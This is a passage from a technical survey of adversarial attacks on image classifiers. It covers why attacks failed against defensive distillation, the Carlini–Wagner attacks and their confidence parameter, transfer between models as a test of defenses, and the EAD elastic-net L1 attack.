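The soft labels contribute little to this. In Papernot and colleagues' table, distillation at T = 1 barely affects JSMA on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack does slightly better than with no distillation. They also tried fixed labels that give the correct class a value of 0.9, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST. Katzir and Elovici instead left out the teacher and the soft labels, trained a single network at a high temperature, and ran it at T = 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network matched the full defense in accuracy and resistance to attack.

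### Why L-BFGS failed

L-BFGS minimizes the cross-entropy for the target class, −log F_t. Carlini and Wagner say it stops on a distilled network because the gradient rounds to zero. But the exact gradient of this loss isn't small. With two classes, the loss has a slope of 1 − F_t, which is almost exactly 1 when the correct class leads by 300 logits.

The trouble comes from computing the loss in two stages. The program first calculates F_t, which rounds to zero, and then takes its logarithm. By the chain rule, the gradient is 1/F_t times the gradient of F_t. With F_t stored as zero, this is zero divided by zero, or simply zero if the program replaces the logarithm of zero with some fixed value. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids the problem:

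$$-\log F_t = Z_{\max} - Z_t + \log\sum_i e^{Z_i-Z_{\max}}$$

With a lead of 300, the right-hand side is 300 and its slope is 1, and a 32-bit number can store either value. Nearly all of the L-BFGS failure therefore seems to come from how the program computed the loss. Carlini and Wagner proposed two other repairs, either using their logit loss or dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

Tests of a simpler attack support this reading. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST and two other collections of character images. The untargeted fast gradient sign method often returned the images unchanged because its gradients had vanished. The targeted version had usable gradients, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the others. Katzir and Elovici found the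 same contrast on their two-digit network. Neither pair reran the L-BFGS attack, but that attack follows the gradient of the same targeted loss.

More precise arithmetic helps an untargeted attack only when the lead is small enough. With two classes, the slope of the attack's loss equals F_t, which is 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ at a lead of 300, however carefully the program computes it. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that, for a lead g, standard code rounds the labeled class's gradient to zero once e⁻ᵍ is too small to change the number 1 when added to it, which in 32 bits happens when g is about 17. The gradients for the other classes stay nonzero until they underflow, and the paper's reformulated loss keeps the labeled class's gradient nonzero for as long.

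This kind of failure has continued to mislead people who test defenses. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same 100-step attack with different losses. Against one CIFAR-10 defense, based on neural level sets, the network's accuracy was 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest lowered the cross-entropy figure to 40.15%. On the other CIFAR-10 defenses, switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini–Wagner loss changed accuracy by less than three percentage points.

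### Why JSMA failed, with and without the softmax

JSMA-F, the version that Papernot and colleagues ran on distilled networks, measures how each pair of pixels affects the target's probability and the combined probability of the other classes. Because probabilities add up to one, these two effects are equal and opposite, so JSMA-F just picks the pair that raises the target's probability fastest. On a distilled network that rate rounds to zero for every pair, so no pair qualifies and the attack stops. In 64-bit arithmetic, a probability doesn't round to zero until the gap between logits reaches about 745, so many of these gradients would have been nonzero.

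Katzir and Elovici explain the failure differently. They argue that the targeted part of JSMA keeps its gradient while the untargeted part loses it. But both gradients vanish together, because JSMA uses probabilities. Their explanation would be right if JSMA used the logarithms of those probabilities.

JSMA-Z, the version that uses logits, has no vanishing gradients, but Carlini and Wagner report that it also fails, which they attribute to how it weighs the classes. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities if another logit is at 10, but JSMA-Z counts the change in full. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA-Z leaves the pixel unchanged. According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits T times larger.

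Larger logits can't be the whole explanation. If distillation only multiplied the logits by 100, both of JSMA-Z's effects would also grow by exactly 100, so the attack would choose the same pixels in the same order and end with the same image. The distilled network's logits must differ from the ordinary network's in some other way. Perhaps changing a pixel tends to raise or lower many logits together. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, but it does affect JSMA-Z. Carlini and Wagner didn't test this possibility.

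### The first break: dividing the logits by T

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defense by repairing JSMA. Since the attacker knows the network, they can undo the inflation by computing

$$\hat F(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

and taking the gradients of this function. Its largest output is always for the same class as the defended network's, so an image that fools one fools the other.

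They made two further changes. Instead of multiplying JSMA's two effects, they subtracted the effect on the other classes from the effect on the target. They also searched single pixels, choosing at each step

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\left(2\,\frac{\partial \hat F(x)_t}{\partial x_p}-\sum_j\frac{\partial \hat F(x)_j}{\partial x_p}\right)$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to one, so the rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Single pixels are enough because any pixel that raises the target's probability also lowers the combined probability of the other classes. JSMA needs pairs when it uses logits because very few pixels both raise the target's logit and lower the rest.

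Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. (Carlini and Wagner give this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but MNIST images have 784, so the figure should be 4.6%.) They write that it also works at every other temperature from 1 to 100. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The attack did better against the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

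### The second break: all three attacks

Unlike the repaired JSMA, the three attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* don't need a correction specific to defensive distillation. If all the logits grow by a factor of 100, the margin loss f does too, and a constant c that is 100 times smaller gives the same c·f. The attacks already search for c, so they end up solving the same problem as before.

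Carlini and Wagner distilled their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at T = 100. The earlier attacks all failed, while the three new ones succeeded on every image. The table gives their mean distances, with the change from the undistilled networks in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 (+18%) | 19 (+19%) | 36 (+9%) | 7.4 (+25%) | 15 (+15%) | 29 (+21%) |
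| L2 | 1.7 (+25%) | 2.2 (+25%) | 2.9 (+12%) | 0.36 (+112%) | 0.60 (+82%) | 0.92 (+80%) |
| L-infinity | 0.14 (+8%) | 0.18 (+13%) | 0.25 (+9%) | 0.002 (−78%) | 0.023 (+77%) | 0.038 (+100%) |

The CIFAR-10 best-case figure of 0.002 for L-infinity is almost certainly a misprint. It equals half a brightness level, and the smallest possible change to a valid image is one level. It also conflicts with the L2 row. If no color value changes by more than 0.002, the L2 distance over 3,072 values is at most 0.11, yet the attack designed to minimize L2 needed 0.36. A figure of 0.02 would fit the rest of the row.

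Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". They describe the L0 and L2 attacks as slightly worse than on the undistilled network and the L-infinity attack as about equal. That is fair for MNIST, where the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and the average L-infinity distance rose by a similar proportion, so fooling the distilled network took noticeably larger changes. These changes were still tiny, since an L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is less than three brightness levels per color value.

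The cause of the increase is unclear. Scaling the logits can't change which inputs are adversarial, so either the retrained network has different decision boundaries or the attack searched it less effectively. The undistilled CIFAR-10 network had badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones, and training on soft labels may have reduced the overfitting. Carlini and Wagner don't report how much the distances vary between training runs.

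Temperature doesn't seem to explain the increase in mean distance, at least on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. For the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05, practically zero. They report no such test for CIFAR-10, where the increase was largest.

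The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also breaks defensive distillation, and it does so without using gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves that image toward the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong. The attack uses only the predicted label, so the size of the logits can't affect it. Adversarial examples made for an undefended network also fool a distilled one.

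### The fast gradient sign puzzle

Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why distillation "still remains effective" against the fast gradient sign method after the logits are divided by T. The method at first fails on a distilled network because the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by T should fix this, since the method needs only the sign of each gradient entry.

They give no numbers for the claim and cite *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report by the inventors of the defense, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), which describes no test with rescaled logits. The report covers the ordinary attack on MNIST with ε = 0.3, which succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the defense also works against fast gradient sign. But a distilled MNIST network misclassified about 1% of unaltered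 images at T = 20. The attack's success rate at T = 100 is close to that, which is what one would expect if the attack returned most images unchanged, as Ross and Doshi-Velez later observed.

With two classes, the targeted method and the untargeted method with rescaled logits produce identical images, because both move each pixel according to the sign of the gradient of Z_t − Z_s. Katzir and Elovici's targeted attack succeeded on a two-class network. With ten classes, the two methods' steps can differ because the rescaled loss mixes the gradients of several classes.

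The observation may reflect a small real effect. Papernot and colleagues mention an independent test in which slightly softened labels, without distillation, gave partial resistance to the fast gradient sign method. Soft labels might curve the loss around each image enough to make a single large step fail, while an attack that recomputes the gradient would adjust for the curvature. Even so, the distilled networks were not robust to single-step changes in general. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that fast gradient sign images made on other networks fooled distilled networks at least as often overall as undefended ones.

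### The defenders' revised version

The inventors of the defense later accepted the diagnosis. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel wrote with four colleagues, lists defensive distillation as a case of gradient masking. A defense that masks gradients hides the ones an attack needs without removing the network's errors. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel state that attackers can evade the original method, and they propose a replacement.

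The new version keeps T = 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits. It still trains two networks, but the first is now used to measure uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel run each training image through it 20 times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and compute how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class. Its training labels split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with a larger share for the outlier class when the logits varied more. These labels are meant to train the network to put strange inputs, including adversarial examples, into the outlier class.

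To resist small changes, they also add a term to the training loss that closely resembles the margin loss:

$$-\gamma\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\neq l,n} Z(x)_j - Z(x)_l,\;\kappa\Big)$$

Here l is the correct class, n is the outlier class, γ is a small weight and κ is 40. As printed, the term is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40 logits, and beyond that point it rewards a larger lead for the wrong class. The signs of γ and κ are probably wrong. With both reversed, the term would reward a larger lead for the correct class, up to 40 logits.

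On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and wrongly assigned fewer than 1% to the outlier class. It recovered the right label or flagged the image for a large fraction of fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distortion below 4. Examples made on separate networks were about as effective as direct attacks, which Papernot and McDaniel take as a sign that the new version doesn't rely on masked gradients.

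The defense did less well against an optimization attack modeled on Carlini and Wagner's. An attacker could still evade it by setting the confidence parameter between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST.

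## The confidence parameter and transfer between models

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed all the others before the loss stops favoring a larger lead. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they attacked distilled networks directly, so the target class only needed the highest logit. A higher κ produces images that are farther from the originals but more likely to transfer, meaning that they also fool a second network that wasn't used to make them. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence adversarial examples to break defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients, and they recommended testing other defenses the same way.

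### What kappa changes

The margin loss is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit, with a floor at −κ. Suppose an image has the logits (2, 5, 12) and the third class is the target. The target logit is 7 above the next highest, so the difference is −7. With κ = 0, the loss is max(−7, 0) = 0 and its gradient is zero, so the distance term moves the image back toward the original. With κ = 20, the loss is max(−7, −20) = −7 and its gradient with respect to the logits is (0, 1, −1). The optimizer keeps lowering the second logit and raising the third until the gap reaches 20.

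With two classes, a lead of κ gives the target the probability

$$F_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Lead κ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of target | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 |

With m classes, the probability is at least 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(−κ)), which is 0.943 for ten classes and a lead of 5. Above a lead of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the two-class probability to exactly 1, so an attacker who set a minimum probability instead of a minimum lead couldn't tell a lead of 20 from one of 40. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) adds that the gradients of probabilities vanish, which makes it hard to push an image farther past the boundary.

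### The same kappa on different networks

Since κ is a number of logits, its meaning depends on how large a network's logits are. In the earlier one-number example, the target class starts 4 logits behind and gains 2 for each unit of change δ. The smallest change that gives it a lead of κ is

$$\delta = \frac{4+\kappa}{2}$$

If the target's logit in a two-class network starts 4 behind the other and gains 2 on it per unit of change to the input, the attack needs a change of 2 for κ = 0 and 12 for κ = 20. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every label the same, but the target now starts 400 behind and gains 200 per unit, so κ = 20 requires a change of only 2.1. On the original scale that is a lead of 0.2, or a probability of 0.55, so the same κ produces an overwhelming misclassification on one network and a marginal one on the other.

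The logits of Carlini and Wagner's distilled MNIST network had a mean L1 norm 83 times that of the ordinary network's logits. If scale were the only difference between the two, κ = 20 on the ordinary network would correspond to about 1,660 on the distilled one. A claim that examples transfer at κ = 20 therefore means little without specifying the network used to generate them. Dividing κ by that network's typical lead on unaltered images would make values more comparable across networks.

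### Why a larger lead helps, and what it costs

Two networks trained for the same task usually have slightly different boundaries. Suppose a second network in the one-number example changes its label at δ = 2.5 instead of 2. An adversarial example made on the first network with κ = 0 stops at 2 and fails on the second. With κ = 1 it reaches 2.5, and any higher κ takes it past both boundaries.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the gap between the boundaries of pairs of models, on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. For most pairs and directions, the gap was smaller than the distance from the input to the nearer model's boundary. The paper concludes that a change needs to be "only slightly larger" than the minimum to transfer. The comparison doesn't show this, because a gap just under the original distance would require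 nearly twice the minimum change.

Those measurements also followed the direction of a single gradient step. An attack that searches for the smallest change can exploit more of the peculiarities of one network, and a second network's boundary may be much farther away in the direction of that change. *TREND* (2020) found that Carlini–Wagner L2 examples with κ = 0 transferred less readily than those from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient-sign steps from a random starting point. It attributes this to low confidence and to changes tailored to a specific network. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer but increased L2 and L-infinity distortion.

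In the one-number example, raising κ from 0 to 20 makes the change six times as large, and the smallest trade-off constant c that works rises from 2 to 12. Real networks aren't linear, so the extra change needed varies from image to image. If no legal image gives the target the required lead, the attack fails.

Distance and confidence rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes an example transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) instead limits the distance and maximizes the confidence within that limit. It also observes that high-confidence examples transfer better but need more modification. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on real computer vision systems, increasing the L2 distortion while holding the L-infinity distortion at 0.1 could improve transfer. Some of the benefit of a high κ may therefore come from changing the image more.

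### The experiment with two halves of MNIST

Earlier research had shown that adversarial examples can transfer between models trained on different data, and even from a neural network to a random forest, a classifier built from decision trees. Carlini and Wagner tested whether stronger misclassification on the first model makes transfer more likely. They split the MNIST training images in half, trained one network on each half, and attacked the first with κ set to values from 0 to 40. They gave the resulting images to the second network and recorded how often it chose the target label and how often it chose any wrong label.

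The transfer rate rose linearly between κ = 0 and κ = 20, where it leveled off at nearly 100%. This fits the account of shifted boundaries. Each image must reach some minimum lead on the first network before it also fools the second, and a linear rise means that these minimums are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 20.

This experiment was an easy test of transfer because the two networks shared an architecture and a task and differed mainly in their training images. It shows that a higher κ helps examples transfer, but Carlini and Wagner don't report the distortion at each κ, so we can't tell how visible the changes were once nearly all the examples transferred.

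When Carlini and Wagner replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100, the examples still transferred, but the rate didn't reach 100% until κ = 40. They don't explain the difference. The distilled network's inflated logits can't be the cause, because the attack measures κ on the ordinary network, and scaling the distilled network's logits doesn't change its labels. Its decision boundaries must differ more from the ordinary network's. This agrees with the direct attacks, which needed somewhat larger changes on the distilled network.

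Later researchers used high-confidence examples to compare the L2 attack with its elastic-net extension, and to attack detectors and MagNet, a defense that cleans its input.

### Transfer as a test of a defense

Carlini and Wagner argue that any defense that provides robustness "*must* somehow break this transferability property". Otherwise, an attacker could create adversarial examples on an undefended model and use them against the defended one.

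The argument holds once it includes a limit on distance. If no image within distance d of the original fools a network, that includes images made on another network, so a single transferred example within d refutes a claim of robustness for that image. But Carlini and Wagner's recommendation sets no limit. With a high enough κ, an attack could turn a 3 into something that people also read as an 8, and a defense doesn't have to stop such an example because 8 is then the right answer.

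A failed transfer proves much less. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. They ran untargeted PGD on 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly, changing no color value by more than 4/255. The table gives the success rates:

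| Examples made on | Tested on ordinary network | Tested on adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.6% | 32.2% |

The upper right figure is the kind of result Carlini and Wagner's transfer test measures, and it makes the defended network look almost invulnerable. Six attacks designed specifically for transfer did little better, reaching at most 2.2%. Yet a direct attack fools the network on nearly a third of the images. The ordinary network has no robustness to PGD, but it misclassified only 5.6% of the examples made on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner recommended a strong direct attack alongside the transfer test, and these numbers show why the transfer test can't replace it.

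Transfer also depends on the source network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than examples made on ordinary ones, in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. A defender who uses only an ordinary source network may therefore be running a weak test.

High transfer rates can also mislead when the changes are large. With a limit of 16/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer, fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks only 6.2% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a high untargeted rate at this limit may reflect general damage to the image rather than a weakness the networks share. The finding in *Defense That Attacks* suggests instead that attacks on adversarially trained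 networks find shared weaknesses. A smaller limit helps to separate the two explanations. So does requiring the second network to give one chosen label, because general damage is unlikely to produce that label out of 1,000.

### When a defense hides its gradients

The transfer test is most useful when a direct attack fails for a technical reason. It takes all its gradients from the source network and needs only a label from the defended one. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend it even for defenses that block gradients completely. In distillation, for example, the rounding that stopped L-BFGS and JSMA-F has no effect on an image made on the source network.

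The test can also reveal a faulty evaluation. An attacker with full access to a network can also submit images made on a different one, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often as a transfer attack with the same distance limit. If the transfer attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack used in the evaluation, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, and hidden gradients are a likely cause.

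Some current defenses, called purifiers, pose this problem. They filter, compress or regenerate an image before a classifier sees it. JPEG compression can't supply ordinary gradients, and computing them through a diffusion model, which removes noise in many steps, often needs more memory than is available. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore ran PGD through a faster diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. With changes of at most 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same undefended classifier, which the attack also used, so an attacker who had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. The source here was a defended system, whereas Carlini and Wagner recommend an undefended one.

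### Transfer between current vision models

High confidence was enough for transfer between two similar MNIST networks. It appears to do much less between ImageNet classifiers of different designs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. They made examples from 1,000 images on ResNet-50 and tried them on networks including ViT and Swin, two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The limit was 16/255. Some of the success rates were:

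| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (source) | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | any wrong label | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| The same with momentum | any wrong label | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS | any wrong label | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Logit attack | chosen label | 57.2% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| L2T | chosen label | 100% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Two of these attacks are relevant to κ, although neither is the Carlini–Wagner attack. Iterative gradient sign keeps raising the loss through all ten steps, even after crossing the decision boundary, but its examples still seldom fool the transformers. The logit attack resembles a margin loss with an unlimited κ, since it raises the target's logit for 300 steps with no floor on the loss, yet it produced the chosen label on ViT for only 2.4% of images. Pushing an example deeper into the wrong class on one network doesn't seem to be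 enough to fool a second network that works differently.

The more successful attacks vary the input before computing the gradient. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. A change to the image that works across these variations depends less on the peculiarities of the source network. The transfer rate between the same two networks can be 7.5% or 90.6%, depending on the attack.

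The rates also depend heavily on the permitted change. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 71.9% of the time on average at 16/255, but only 14.3% at 4/255. For plain PGD the figures were 6.2% and 2.8%, and PGD examples made to produce a chosen label never transferred at either limit. Their PGD rate for a ViT at 16/255 was 3.0%, lower than the 7.5% that Wang, Ge and colleagues found for a similar attack, probably in part because Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label, including those the network would have given without an attack.

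## The elastic-net extension to L1

None of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks minimizes the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the L2 attack to cover it. Their elastic-net attack to deep neural networks (EAD) keeps the margin loss f, the confidence parameter κ and the search for the constant c, and adds one term to the objective:

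$$\text{minimize } c\cdot f(x,t)+\beta\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } x\in[0,1]^n$$

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one, and β sets the weight of the L1 distance. With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner L2 problem. Statisticians call a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties elastic-net regularization, and use it in regression to select a few relevant variables from many candidates.

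### Why an L1 penalty leaves pixels unchanged

Suppose the target class is 2 logits behind. Pixel A gains it 4 logits per unit of change and pixel B gains it 3. The table gives the smallest change that brings the target level, as measured by the two distance terms together:

| β | Change to A | Change to B | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
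| 3 or more | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The squared distance has a slope of 2δ, which is almost zero for a small change. The first bit of change to any pixel therefore adds almost nothing to the distance, and the L2 attack alters every pixel that has some influence on the result. The L1 distance grows by the same amount for every unit of change. Pixel B needs a third of a unit per logit and pixel A needs a quarter, so minimizing the L1 distance means using B only when A can move no further. Under the mixed penalty, B stays unchanged once β reaches 3, but this sparser change has a larger L2 distance and a larger maximum change.

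### Where tanh and Adam fall short

Chen and colleagues first tried to solve the new problem with Carlini and Wagner's method, which used the tanh change of variables and Adam. The results hardly depended on β. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distortion from 22.46 to 22.27, while with EAD's own algorithm it fell from 22.63 to 13.56. The results were just as insensitive to β with three other optimizers.

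They attribute this to the kink in the L1 penalty at zero. The penalty's slope is β or −β however small the change is, so its pull doesn't weaken as a pixel nears its original value. If a pixel has changed by 0.004 and each step moves it 0.01 toward the original, it goes to −0.006, then back to 0.004, and never lands on zero. Smaller steps narrow the swing but take longer. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) gives the error after T steps as proportional to 1/√T for methods of this kind, and to 1/T for methods that handle the kink separately. These rates come from the theory of convex functions, so they are only a guide for neural networks.

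### The shrinkage step

EAD uses the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which handles the kink separately. Write g(x) for the objective without its L1 term. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step of size α on g, which gives z = x − α∇g(x), and then adjusts every pixel by this rule:

$$[S_\beta(z)]_i=\begin{cases}\min(z_i-\beta,\,1) & \text{if } z_i-x_{0i}>\beta\\ x_{0i} & \text{if } |z_i-x_{0i}|\le\beta\\ \max(z_i+\beta,\,0) & \text{if } z_i-x_{0i}<-\beta\end{cases}$$

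A pixel within β of its original value returns exactly to that value. Any other pixel moves back by β, and the limits of 0 and 1 keep it legal without tanh. Here is one step on three pixels, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001:

| Pixel | Original | Current | Gradient of g | After gradient step | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2 | 0.32 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.4995 | 0.50 |
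| 3 | 0.98 | 0.995 | −1 | 1.005 | 1 |

Pixel 1 has a strong gradient and keeps nearly all of its new change. Pixel 2 has a weak one, so the rule cancels its change. Pixel 3 would end at 1.004, so the rule clips it to 1.

In practice EAD runs a faster version with momentum, FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle (2009) introduced in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*. It computes the next gradient at a point slightly farther along the direction of travel:

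$$y^{(k+1)}=x^{(k+1)}+\frac{k}{k+3}\big(x^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)}\big)$$

If pixel 1 went from 0.30 to 0.319 at k = 9, the factor is 0.75 and the next gradient step starts from 0.333. The point y can fall outside the legal range, but the attack returns only values of x, which always stay within it.

### A threshold that ignores the step size

Standard ISTA uses αβ as its threshold, not β. Both Matyasko and Chau and the textbook chapter *The Proximal Gradient Method* include the step size. The reason is short. Once the gradient step has reached z, the shrinkage step should choose the pixel value u that minimizes

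$$\beta\,|u-x_0|+\frac{(u-z)^2}{2\alpha}$$

For u above x₀ the slope is β + (u − z)/α, which is zero at u = z − αβ. Chen and colleagues' proof that their step is optimal leaves α out of this expression, so it holds only for α = 1, but their experiments start with α = 0.01. With the correct threshold of 0.00001, pixel 2 in the three-pixel example would keep almost all of its small change.

With a threshold of β, a changed pixel settles where the gradient of g has magnitude β/α. At a step size of α = 0.01, the effective L1 weight is therefore 100 times the stated one. In the attack library Torchattacks, EAD's step size shrinks during a run while the threshold stays at β, so the effective weight grows. For β = 0.001, it is 0.1 at the start, 0.2 after three quarters of the iterations and 1 after 99% of them.

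The published results fit this account. If the factor is about 100, EAD at β = 0.0001 should resemble tanh with Adam at β = 0.01. For the easiest target on MNIST, it does:

| Method | Stated β | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.0001 | 12.79 | 1.372 | 0.388 |
| tanh with Adam | 0.01 | 12.98 | 1.380 | 0.389 |

The L1 distortions differ more on CIFAR-10, at 4.64 for EAD and 5.96 for tanh. EAD's lower distortion may come from the shrinkage step or from the growing weight.

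Much of the apparent failure of tanh with Adam therefore follows from the stated objective. At β = 0.01, its average MNIST example has a squared L2 distance of about 4.1, and the L1 term adds only 0.22, so reducing that term would improve the objective very little. EAD's examples at the same β total about 5.9 on the same two terms, against 4.3 for tanh, so they are worse by the objective both methods were given. Chen and colleagues did not test tanh with β above 0.01, and a value of 1 might well have produced sparse changes.

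The mislabeled β does no harm to an attacker who wants a small L1 distance, but it matters to anyone who reimplements the attack. Correcting the threshold while keeping β = 0.001 gives something very close to the original Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Results at β = 0.001

EAD can choose its final example from the successful iterates in two ways. The elastic-net rule selects the iterate with the smallest β·L1 + L2², and the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest L1 distance. At β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is nearly the same as choosing the smallest L2 distance, since on MNIST the L1 term contributes about 0.02 to a total of 4.

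For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues ran both EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine values of c and 1,000 iterations for each value. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. The table shows average distortions for random targets. Every attack had a 100% success rate except the iterative gradient method on ImageNet, which had a 77% success rate.

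| Attack | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 | ImageNet L1 | ImageNet L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.97 | 13.62 | 0.39 | 232.2 | 0.71 |
| Iterative gradient method for L1 | 32.94 | 2.61 | 17.53 | 0.50 | 526.4 | 1.61 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 8.18 | 0.50 | 69.47 | 1.56 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 40.9 | 1.60 |

The gain is largest on ImageNet, where the L1 rule cuts the L1 distortion to less than a fifth of the Carlini–Wagner figure. But the L2 distortion more than doubles, and the average largest change rises from 0.03 to 0.293 (from about 8 brightness levels to 75).

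The ratio of L1 to L2 roughly measures how sparse a change is. If k color values all change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the ratio is √k, so its square estimates how many values changed. For an ImageNet picture, which has 268,203 values, this estimate is about 108,000 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, about 2,000 for EAD with the elastic-net rule, and about 650 for EAD with the L1 rule.

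A larger β doesn't always reduce L1 further. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average L1 falls to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rises back to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to excessive shrinking.

They also argue that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient measures of robustness, because EAD always succeeds even though its distortions are large under both. That doesn't follow, since larger changes make an attack easier. The better argument for testing L1 is that a network may resist changes spread over many pixels but still be fooled by large changes to a few.

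### Transfer to a distilled network

EAD also breaks defensive distillation directly, at every temperature tested from 1 to 100. For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues made examples on an ordinary MNIST network and gave them to one distilled at T = 100. Hardly any transferred with κ = 0. At higher κ, EAD's success rate peaked at 98.6% (κ = 50) and the Carlini–Wagner attack's at 87.4% (κ = 40). With the hardest target for each image, the best rates were 87% for EAD and 30.5% for Carlini–Wagner.

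Carlini and Wagner had reported a 100% transfer rate for their own examples at κ = 40, in what was meant to be the same experiment. The two results differ by more than 12 points, which is as large as EAD's advantage. One likely cause is that Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 10,000 iterations for each c, ten times as many as Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues note that for a large κ the optimizer may fail to find an example with the required lead. Differences in how the networks were trained could also contribute.

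Chen and colleagues attribute EAD's better transfer to the shrinkage step, which they call a robust version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A later test suggests that this explanation depends on κ.

### The Madry network

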